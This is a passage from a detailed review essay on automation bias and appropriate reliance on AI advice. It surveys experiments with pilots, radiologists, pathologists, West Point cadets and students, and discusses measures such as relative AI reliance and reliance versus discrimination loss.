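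People can also follow a system they don't believe in order to avoid blame. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable at predicting behaviour, but preferred to use them because this reduced their professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count this as automation bias, because it results from an incentive rather than a misjudgement of the tool.

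The main rival to this account is that people trust machines too much. Skitka and colleagues argued in 2000 that the bias comes from limits on attention and effort rather than from a belief that computers have superior authority. They found that this belief was only weakly related to commission errors, although in their earlier work it strongly predicted whether people followed a computer's recommendation against the evidence. They attribute the difference to how easy the information was to find. People's beliefs about computers mattered more when all the data were in front of them and little effort was needed, while their willingness to search mattered more when they had to look for information.

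Both accounts may therefore be right about different cases, with limited effort mostly producing weak bias and excessive trust mostly producing strong bias. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, the bias also tends to be greater when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps people analyse a situation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* adds that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance.

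### Wrong suggestions in medicine

Lyell and colleagues (2017) tested 120 final-year medical students on simulated electronic prescribing. Each student worked through several scenarios, in which software gave correct advice, wrong advice or none. The scenarios also varied in complexity and in whether they included interruptions. In the simpler scenarios, omission errors rose by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent when the software was wrong, compared with no software. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the wrong advice, which is why Jovchevski and colleagues class this as weak bias.

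Specialists make these errors too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, and the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow them. But in the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more susceptible to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This may be because experience makes wrong suggestions easier to recognise, but also gives people many more hours in which the system worked perfectly and checking found nothing.

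Rosbach and colleagues (2025) studied experts who had formed their own opinion before relying on the AI. They asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI help and with and without time pressure. The pathologists made 560 estimates with AI help. In 67 of these, they abandoned their own assessment for a contradictory AI recommendation. Switching improved 29 of the estimates and turned 38 correct assessments into errors.

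The 38 errors are about 7 per cent of all the estimates made with AI help, which does not suggest that the experts routinely deferred to the AI. But when they gave way, they were wrong to do so 57 per cent of the time. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

Jovchevski and colleagues regard the 38 cases as strong automation bias because the pathologists had already reached the right answer. But they did not control for how confident the pathologists were. An expert who is unsure of an estimate and has had good experience with the system may be sensible to defer to it, even if the system's advice turns out to be wrong.

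Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive if it exceeds what the system's actual performance justifies, however unsure the person feels. In their example, a loan officer tentatively judges an applicant with an irregular income creditworthy, but an AI system rates the applicant high risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people who live on short-term work, but defers to the system because it has usually been accurate.

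The example is persuasive because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the system and ignores it. Rosbach's pathologists may have had no such reason. If we judge them by the 38 bad outcomes without knowing what they could have known about the AI's reliability, we risk calling it bias whenever someone follows bad advice. The experiment shows that AI can lead experts to abandon correct answers, but it doesn't show how many of those decisions were unreasonable.

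### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* tested whether future officers follow wrong advice more often than civilians do. The researchers surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had answered the same survey in 2022. Everyone in this comparison group was 25 or under and had some university education.

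Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave a first answer in each round. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, which could be right or wrong, and they could change their answer. The researchers looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where all three features provided enough information to check the advice. In the harder rounds, the picture hid one feature completely.

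When the AI gave advice in the easier rounds, the public switched to a wrong answer on that advice 9.0 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent for the cadets. These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the predicted rates were 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets.

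The cadets' training may explain the difference, since they learn about military technology and scored higher on knowledge of AI. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public got 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing loses little by adopting the AI's answer. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of ability. Millions of people also began using chatbots in the three years between the surveys, so the cadets had more chance to learn that AI makes mistakes.

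Both samples were recorded as rejecting correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, but this probably doesn't mean that people refused good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The researchers appear to have counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so anyone who already agreed with the advice would count as rejecting it. The totals, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are about what one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice. Four of the nine conditions had an AI giving advice that could be checked against the picture, so 702 people playing five rounds each would give about 1,560 such rounds (702 × 5 × 4/9).

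If so, a participant who correctly identified a plane and then saw the AI agree counted as rejecting correct advice. This must have happened often, at least among cadets, who usually identified the planes correctly without help. The 45 per cent is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion. The rates for wrong advice include rounds in which the AI repeated the participant's own mistake, leaving no wrong answer to switch to, so people who disagreed with the AI probably switched to its wrong answer more often than the reported rates.

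### The same wrong advice from a person

None of this establishes that people follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine. Testing that would require a comparison group that got the same wrong advice from a person.

Most of the best-known studies don't compare wrong advice from a machine with the same advice from a person. Mosier and colleagues compared an automated checklist with a traditional one in 1992. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared an aid with no aid, and Lyell and colleagues compared software with no software. The radiologists in Dratsch's study and the pathologists in Rosbach's received suggestions only from AI. These experiments show that wrong automated advice does harm, but the same advice from a confident colleague might have done just as much.

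Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, in experiments with citizens and civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence that participants followed the prediction more often when they believed it came from an algorithm.

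The teacher's ethnic background also varied in one experiment. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This selective adherence did not differ significantly between the algorithm's advice and the expert's.

Selective adherence can make human review unfair even if the algorithm errs equally often for each group. Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts low performance for 10 out of every 100 minority teachers and 10 out of every 100 other teachers. If officials accept 6 of the 10 wrong predictions about minority teachers but only 4 of the 10 about other teachers, minority teachers receive wrong decisions at a 50% higher rate. The officials correct some errors in both groups but introduce a disparity that the predictions did not have. Measuring the officials' average reliance on the algorithm would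 not reveal this disparity.

Pearson and colleagues also found little difference between sources in their experiment, mentioned earlier, on telling real faces from synthetic ones. The 295 participants judged 80 faces, and the guidance they received was wrong for half of the faces. The table shows how many mistakes participants made on average.

| Guidance label | Mistakes with correct guidance (40 faces) | Mistakes with wrong guidance (40 faces) |
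|---|---|---|
| AI | 9.5 | 17.9 |
| Human | 9.8 | 16.7 |

Participants made many more mistakes with wrong guidance than with correct guidance, whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from humans. Across 40 faces, they made an average of 1.2 more mistakes when wrong guidance was labelled as AI than when it was labelled as human. Judging by the reported standard errors, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eight if the label made no difference. The true gap could plausibly be as large as 2.7 faces, so the experiment can't rule out a small effect.

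Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI may be "uniquely placed" to bias people, because positive attitudes to AI were significantly associated with worse performance only among participants with AI guidance. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this result, because the associations in the two groups may not differ significantly from each other. The study also used different questionnaires to measure attitudes to AI and trust in humans, so the two are hard to compare.

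In *What is Human in Judgment?*, the public switched answers in 12.1 per cent of rounds with advice from an AI and 11.1 per cent with advice from a human analyst. The cadets switched in 6.5 and 6.1 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. The cadets responded more to what they read about the adviser's training, switching in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still undergoing testing. These figures combine right and wrong advice, so they are only an indirect test of automation bias.

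Two other experiments did find that people favored arguments labeled as coming from a machine. Logg and colleagues cite Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in which people solving logic problems agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system", a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, than when it came from a human. In a later study by Dijkstra, people still preferred the system after seeing it make mistakes.

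The other is by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), and Jovchevski and colleagues consider it strong support for strong automation bias. Participants played six rounds of a game in which they decided whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's past choices. In the fourth round, some received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or an expert. Among participants who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 per cent when AI advice told them to cooperate. The same advice from an expert had no significant effect.

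That is a large change for people who had already formed the opposite opinion. However, past choices don't determine what another player will do next, so the evidence against the advice was weaker than a reading from an accurate cockpit instrument. A participant could reasonably have thought the AI had found a pattern in the other player's behaviour.

| Study | What the advice concerned | Human source | Effect of the machine label |
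|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | A teacher's performance | Expert | None found |
| Pearson and colleagues | Whether a face is real | Unspecified humans | No detectable difference |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | Whether an aircraft is hostile | Analyst | No significant difference in switching |
| Dijkstra and colleagues | Logic problems | Unspecified human | More agreement |
| Klingbeil and colleagues | Whether to cooperate in a game | Expert | More reliance |

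The expertise of the human adviser doesn't explain the pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared a machine with an expert, as did Klingbeil's team, but their results differed. People's own evidence may matter more. They can compare advice with a face, an aircraft or a set of facts about a teacher. A difficult logic problem or an unpredictable opponent gives them less to compare it with, so they may rely on their opinion of the source. But Skitka and colleagues found that beliefs about computers mattered most when the contrary data were easiest to see, which conflicts with this explanation. No experiment here varied both the evidence and the source.

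All five comparisons concern explicit advice, so they test only commission errors. Omission errors may depend more on whether the source is a machine, because people seldom have a colleague who watches every gauge continuously and speaks only when something is wrong. An experimenter could test this by telling half the participants in a flight simulator that a person is monitoring the instruments and the other half that a computer is, then giving neither group a warning when the same fault occurs.

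## Appropriate reliance: knowing when to follow advice

A pilot who follows a computer's advice when a cockpit gauge contradicts it has clearly relied on the advice too much. Most people can't check advice this way. They have to decide whether to follow it without knowing whether it is right, and sometimes they will follow bad advice for good reasons. We therefore can't judge how well people use advice only by how often they follow it when it is wrong.

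### Four outcomes and how to score them

In a yes-or-no decision, the advice is either right or wrong, and the person either follows it or overrides it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, name the four possible outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct adherence (right decision) | Wrong overriding (wrong decision) |
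| Advice is wrong | Wrong adherence (wrong decision) | Correct overriding (right decision) |

How often someone follows advice is a poor measure of how well they decide. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right in seven cases out of ten, and a person follows it in seven of the ten. If those are the seven cases where the AI is right, the person gets all ten decisions right. If they include all three cases where it is wrong, the person gets four right. Someone who follows the AI in seven cases chosen at random gets 5.8 right on average.

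These outcomes don't show whether the advice changed anything. A doctor who has already diagnosed cancer, and then sees an AI give the same diagnosis, counts as following correct advice even if she would have ignored the AI had it disagreed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore use the judge–advisor system, in which people answer once before they see the advice. They leave out the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two measures from the rest:

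relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

Suppose a student starts with a wrong answer and gets correct advice 20 times. If she switches to the correct answer 15 times, her relative AI reliance is 0.75. Suppose she also starts with a correct answer and gets wrong advice 10 times. If she keeps her answer 4 times, her relative self-reliance is 0.4. Someone who follows all advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who ignores all advice scores the reverse.

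Researchers need to measure both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because a rise in one may only mean that people follow the AI more, or less, in general. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based ones. But they lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, so participants seem to have followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong.

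A single combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong, because when an adviser is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more tends to raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without (40.0 per cent), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

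Researchers also disagree about what to call it when a person abandons a wrong answer to follow correct advice. Some call this "appropriate reliance" and others "beneficial over-reliance", according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

### When following wrong advice is the right decision

Suppose an adviser is right 90 per cent of the time. Anna, working alone, is right 60 per cent of the time, and she can't tell the adviser's good recommendations from its bad ones. If she always follows the advice, she will be right 90 per cent of the time. Ben has the same ability and the same adviser, but he follows the advice in a random half of cases and uses his own judgement in the rest. He will be right 75 per cent of the time (half of 90 plus half of 60).

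Over 100 cases, Anna follows all ten wrong recommendations, while Ben deliberately follows only five. But Ben decides 50 of the cases himself and gets 20 of those wrong, so he makes 25 mistakes in total and Anna makes 10. Anna makes better decisions even though her relative self-reliance is zero, the worst possible score.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that counting mistakes can even lead to the wrong diagnosis. Suppose Ben starts following the advice in 90 cases out of 100. He now makes 9 mistakes by following wrong advice and 4 by trusting himself. A researcher who defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice would conclude that overreliance is Ben's main problem, since it accounts for 9 of his 13 mistakes. But he can improve only by following the advice more.

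Anna's policy is best only because she can't tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no detectable pattern, from systematic ones. If a program that checks moles makes only random errors, a less accurate dermatologist should always follow it. But if the program tends to fail on blurred photographs and he does better on those, he should overrule it there.

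We can judge a decision by how it turned out or by whether it was the best one given what the person knew. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of a weather forecast. If it doesn't rain, she carried it for nothing, but taking it may still have been the right decision. Fok and Weld (2023), cited by Guo and colleagues, call these standards outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. By the strategy-graded standard, a person relies on advice appropriately if they follow it when the available information makes it more likely to be right than their own judgement, and don't follow it otherwise.

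The second standard is fairer but harder to apply, because a researcher has to establish what the person could have known. It doesn't excuse someone who could easily have found out more, such as the doctor who never opened the record that listed her patient's allergy.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

People can lose accuracy by following advice too often or too rarely, and also by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measure these losses separately. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer over their own. They compare the person with a perfectly rational decision-maker who chooses between the same two answers.

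Suppose a dermatologist and a program disagree about whether each of 100 moles is cancerous. In 60 cases the photograph is sharp, and the program is right 90 per cent of the time. In the other 40 the photograph is blurred, and the program is right 30 per cent of the time. Because the two always disagree, the dermatologist is right whenever the program is wrong.

| Policy | Right decisions out of 100 |
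|---|---|
| Always follow the program | 66 |
| Follow it on all 60 sharp photographs and no blurred ones | 82 |
| Follow it 70 times, choosing as well as possible (60 sharp, 10 blurred) | 78 |
| What the dermatologist does: follow it 70 times (50 sharp, 20 blurred) | 66 |

Always trusting the program gets 66 decisions right, and always trusting the dermatologist gets only 34. Guo and colleagues call the better of these two scores the rational baseline. The rational benchmark is 82, the score for making the best choice in every case. The difference of 16 is the most that anyone could gain by deciding case by case, and Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of it:

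reliance loss = (82 − 78) / 16 = 0.25

discrimination loss = (78 − 66) / 16 = 0.75

The dermatologist follows the program in 70 cases when 60 would be best, but he loses only 4 right decisions that way, compared with 12 from following it on the wrong photographs. Telling him that the program struggles with blurred photographs could therefore help much more than telling him to trust it less. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, a remedy for one kind of loss will probably affect the other too.

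Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this was because explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

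In the second experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought their overall reliance closer to the best level without helping them see when the AI was wrong.

In the third, by Lai and Tan (2019), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by overruling it. Such an experiment can show whether people defer enough, but it provides little evidence about whether they know when not to defer.

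Guo and colleagues may overestimate the discrimination losses. When every case is different, nobody can calculate exactly how predictable each outcome was. Their main method assumes that a rational person could have predicted every outcome in the data, so it counts some unavoidable mistakes as failures to tell cases apart. This in effect brings back some of the hindsight that the framework is meant to remove. They report that a more cautious calculation, which groups similar cases together, supports the same conclusions.

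### Could participants have known better?

Researchers can say that people misjudged when to follow advice only if those people had enough information to judge it well. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their standard applied to 39 of these, and the researchers in all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as overreliance. Only 10 of the 39 studies gave participants in at least one condition enough information for a perfect reasoner to work out the best response.

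To show what can go wrong, Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study in which an AI predicts whether flights will be delayed. Participants learn that it is right 80 per cent of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. Suppose 10 flights in 100 are delayed, and the AI predicts a delay for 8 of them, but also for 18 of the 90 that leave on time. It is right for 80 of the 100 flights, as participants were told, but only 8 of its 26 delay predictions, or 31 per cent, are correct.

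In the imaginary study, participants who trusted the AI's warnings of a delay would usually be wrong, and they could not have learned this from their instructions. They also see the AI's confidence in each prediction, but they can't tell whether this figure is the chance that it is right about flights of this kind in general, or only about those it predicts will be delayed.

Participants may not know what counts as a good decision either. In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers judged answers by one rule and paid participants by another. Fourteen paid everyone a flat amount, so participants could not tell from their pay whether some mistakes were worse than others.

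Some conclusions hold despite this criticism. If researchers randomly give some people an AI's advice, and those people make more accurate decisions than people who didn't get it, the advice probably helped. But that result doesn't show that the people without advice decided badly given what they knew.

Hullman and colleagues argue that participants' prior knowledge of flights can't replace complete instructions, because the study would then partly test whether their beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. This criticism applies less to Skitka's simulated flight task, where participants could check the automated aid against instruments that were always accurate. For the other studies, it means we can't tell whether participants decided well.

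Outcome feedback can supply some of the missing information, but researchers seldom provide it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that 10 of 74 studies of people working with AI provided outcome feedback. They also cite a survey of 124 studies in which only 6 did.

### What people learn from outcome feedback

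In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues used their reasoning questions to test whether students could learn how reliable a chatbot was. Students first answered the questions alone and then discussed five of them with the language model GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's first answer, and the researchers recorded how many students switched answers.

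In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, 95 per cent switched if the model had always been right, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. The second experiment repeated this with 128 students but gave no feedback, and the model's record made no difference (90, 88 and 89 per cent).

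Those students were easy to persuade because the last question was always one they were unsure about. In the third experiment, which had 420 students, the last question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence (95 per cent on average). The model always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see only a static hint, a single line naming one of the answers as correct. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

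| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Static hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Static hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When students got feedback, they followed a model with a good record far more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, they followed the model with the bad record slightly more, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35). With feedback, the record also affected how much students followed hints, and this effect was not significantly smaller than in conversation. Students may therefore have just learned whether the model's answers were worth copying, without forming a closer bond by talking to it. Conversation made the model more persuasive regardless of its record.

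When the model had a good record, feedback made outcomes worse, because 67 per cent of students gave up a right answer, compared with 38 per cent without feedback. But it is hard to call this bad judgement, since the students had good reason to think the model was right again. They had just seen it get four questions out of four right, while they had got only two right, on questions where they had also felt confident.

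Students without feedback noticed some bad arguments. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model's answer differed from theirs, the model persuaded them 81 per cent of the time if its answer was right and 48 per cent if it was wrong. With hints, right answers were no more persuasive than wrong ones (25 and 32 per cent), so students probably recognised the wrong answers from the arguments. But resisting a false claim did not make students more suspicious of the model in the last conversation. Without the correct answers, they couldn't be sure they had been right to resist.

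People tend to trust a chatbot from the start and lose that trust when they see it make mistakes. In the first experiment, the model that was always wrong persuaded 56 per cent of the students it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35 per cent in the fourth. This kind of learning is slower outside the laboratory. The effects of bad financial advice may take years to appear, and even then the investor may not know whether to blame the adviser or the market.

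### Judging an adviser without feedback

People who never learn the correct answers can still use other signs to judge whether to trust an adviser, such as its stated accuracy. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on systems that researchers described as more accurate. Stated accuracy can help people decide how much to rely on an adviser overall, but as the flight example shows, an adviser that is accurate on average can still be wrong most of the time when it gives a particular answer.

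The stated accuracy may also come from easier or harder cases than the ones a person faces. Hullman and colleagues found studies in which participants learned how accurate the AI had been in earlier tests but then saw cases on which its accuracy differed. People also need to know their own accuracy, which participants in Dietvorst's airline task greatly overestimated.

An adviser's confidence in each answer could help people judge which answers are likely to be right, unlike its average accuracy. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that a simple indicator of an AI's confidence may help people adjust how much they rely on it. But the indicator is useful only if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. People can take it at face value only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time.

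Human advisers can also reveal uncertainty by giving a range with their best guess, as they did in Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments. An adviser who says the US constitution was signed between 1100 and 2020 clearly doesn't know the date. A chatbot can give a wrong answer in the same fluent and confident prose as a right one, and Jones and colleagues suggest that this may have made it harder for students to notice poor answers.

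People also judge advisers by whether they agree with them. According to Jones and colleagues, Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, because they trusted those who confidently agreed with them. This works if people are usually right themselves. On a question with two possible answers, if a person is right with probability p, an adviser is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

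chance of agreeing = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

| Person is right | Adviser who is right 90% of the time agrees | Adviser who is right 60% of the time agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 66% | 54% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 30% of the time | 34% | 46% |

Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time will agree more often with the better adviser. Someone who is guessing can't tell from agreement which adviser is better. On trick questions, where most people's first answer is wrong, the worse adviser agrees with them more often and will seem more trustworthy.

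Jones and colleagues deliberately removed agreement as a cue. Students had been wrong on half of the first four questions, and the model agreed with them on half, whatever its record. Agreement would have been useless on these questions anyway, because students in all three experiments were about as accurate as someone guessing. People might therefore do better without feedback when they know the subject well.

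Agreement is also misleading if the adviser shares the person's misconceptions or is a sycophantic chatbot that would have agreed with almost anything. Agreement can make people less careful too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion.

What people already know about a subject can help them judge advice about it. Someone who knows roughly when the United States became independent will distrust an adviser who dates its constitution to 1450. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that people who were 90 per cent sure of their first answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept an opposing argument from the model if it was true than if it was false. The difference was about 1 point for people who were only 50 per cent sure, which suggests that prior knowledge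 does little to help people judge advice when they are most likely to need it.

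## What advice does to a person's confidence, biases and skills

Having an adviser may make people less willing to say they don't know an answer, even when they know too little to judge the advice. It may also change how confident they feel, which mistakes they later make on their own, and how well they can work without help. Researchers miss these effects if they only count right and wrong answers on the questions where people had advice. Most experiments on these effects compare people who get advice from AI with people who get none, so they show how AI advice affects people but not whether human advice would do the same.

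### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films. These included the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose these questions because the model nearly always got them wrong. People seldom write about such details online, so a model trained largely on online text tends to make up an answer.

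Study 1b replicated Study 1a. In Study 1b and all later studies, participants with AI saw answers that the researchers had saved from Study 1a. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request. In Studies 2 to 4, the researchers also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. The table shows the percentage of questions that participants declined and the percentage they got right.

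| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 3 | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 4 | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every study. Across the unpaid groups in the last three studies, participants got 27.5 per cent of the questions right without AI and 9.2 per cent with it.

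People with AI were also much more confident in their answers. In Study 2, the only study that measured confidence, unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, on a scale from 0 to 100. People with AI declined fewer questions, but that explains at most part of this gap. Even if everyone who declined without AI had reported zero confidence, the average for answers given without AI would be only about 36.

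### What the chosen questions can show

Because the researchers assigned access to AI at random, we can be confident that it caused these changes. Good advice normally makes people both more willing to answer and more likely to be right, but the study separated these effects by using questions that the AI got wrong. On these questions, people became more willing to answer but less accurate, so even bad advice can stop people admitting that they don't know.

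The advice must also have led some people to give up right answers, because the groups with AI answered more questions but got fewer right in total. But the scoring probably exaggerates this loss. According to the paper's supplement, "a car" counted as a right answer for Monica's vehicle, and green, brown and blue all counted for the colour of a cartoon turtle. These answers are easy to guess alone, while anyone who copied the model's claim that Monica drives a Fiat 500 was marked wrong.

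The experiments don't show how often AI has this effect in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong. They also tried newer models, including GPT-5.5, which got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" responses by as much. If it does, many of the extra answers people give will be correct.

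Marcoccia and colleagues show that the AI's advice did harm, and they argue that following it cannot have been sensible delegation because it was usually wrong. But the participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and they received no feedback, so following the advice may have been reasonable given what they knew.

Payment gave participants a reason to decline questions they would probably get wrong, because a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong answer lost 10. In Study 3, paid participants with AI got 16 per cent of the questions right and 76 per cent wrong, so they lost an average of 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about half a cent per question, so both groups would have done better to decline every question.

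In Study 3, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 out of six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't, and they got more questions right. In Study 4 they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, but payment still doubled the share of right answers, from 7 to 14 per cent, so it must have made people more willing to overrule the AI. The researchers had expected payment to increase "I don't know" answers less among people with AI than among those without it, but found no significant difference. Payment left most of the AI's effect in place, though participants could gain or lose no more than 60 cents in total.

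None of the five experiments included a human adviser, and a friend who claimed to know the film might have been just as persuasive. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast their participants' deference with the usual finding that people discount advice, but the two are hard to compare because people in the judge–advisor system commit to an answer before they see any advice. Participants in these experiments did not, and many would have had no answer to defend.

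### Answers that people could have checked

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions where people could work out that the AI was wrong. For their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, they adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but a little arithmetic shows that it costs 5.

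Participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice (about 80 per cent of the time, compared with over 90 per cent), according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Across all three experiments, people accepted the chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time, as Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

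The figures for people who opened the chat may not apply to everyone, because people who choose to ask for help are probably less sure of their own answers. The accuracy figures avoid this problem because they include people who never opened the chat. Participants got about 46 per cent of the questions right without AI, 71 per cent when the AI gave correct answers and 31 per cent when it gave wrong ones. If the AI is right in a share q of cases, and people keep responding to it in the same way, their overall accuracy is 71q + 31(1 − q) per cent. Even this uncritical use would therefore improve people's results if the AI were right more than 37.5 per cent of the time.

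Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even when its answers were wrong. According to Marcoccia and colleagues' summary of the experiments, neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated this effect. The experiments compared people who had the chatbot with people working unaided, so they don't show whether a human adviser would raise confidence as much.

### How confident the adviser seems

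People also have to judge how sure an adviser is. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming tested whether people judge this differently for machines and humans. Across seven experiments, a total of about 500 participants watched human and AI agents make decisions and rated how confident each agent was.

The preprint *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems* reports that people thought an AI was more confident than a human even when the two behaved identically. This effect was weaker for more subjective decisions about emotions than for decisions about images and general knowledge. An experiment that varied what people believed about the agents' abilities showed that these beliefs contributed to the effect. The effect therefore seems to come from people's expectation that machines are accurate, and might disappear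 for a machine they thought was bad at the task.

This could matter because a slow answer can be a useful warning that an adviser is unsure, and Colombatto and Fleming found that people do take response times into account. If people make more allowance for a slow machine than for a slow colleague, they may miss a sign that the machine's answer is doubtful. But participants only watched the agents and rated them, so we don't know whether they would have followed the AI's advice more. Other research suggests that an AI's confidence affects whether people accept its advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), people rejected even accurate suggestions when the AI expressed low and poorly calibrated confidence.

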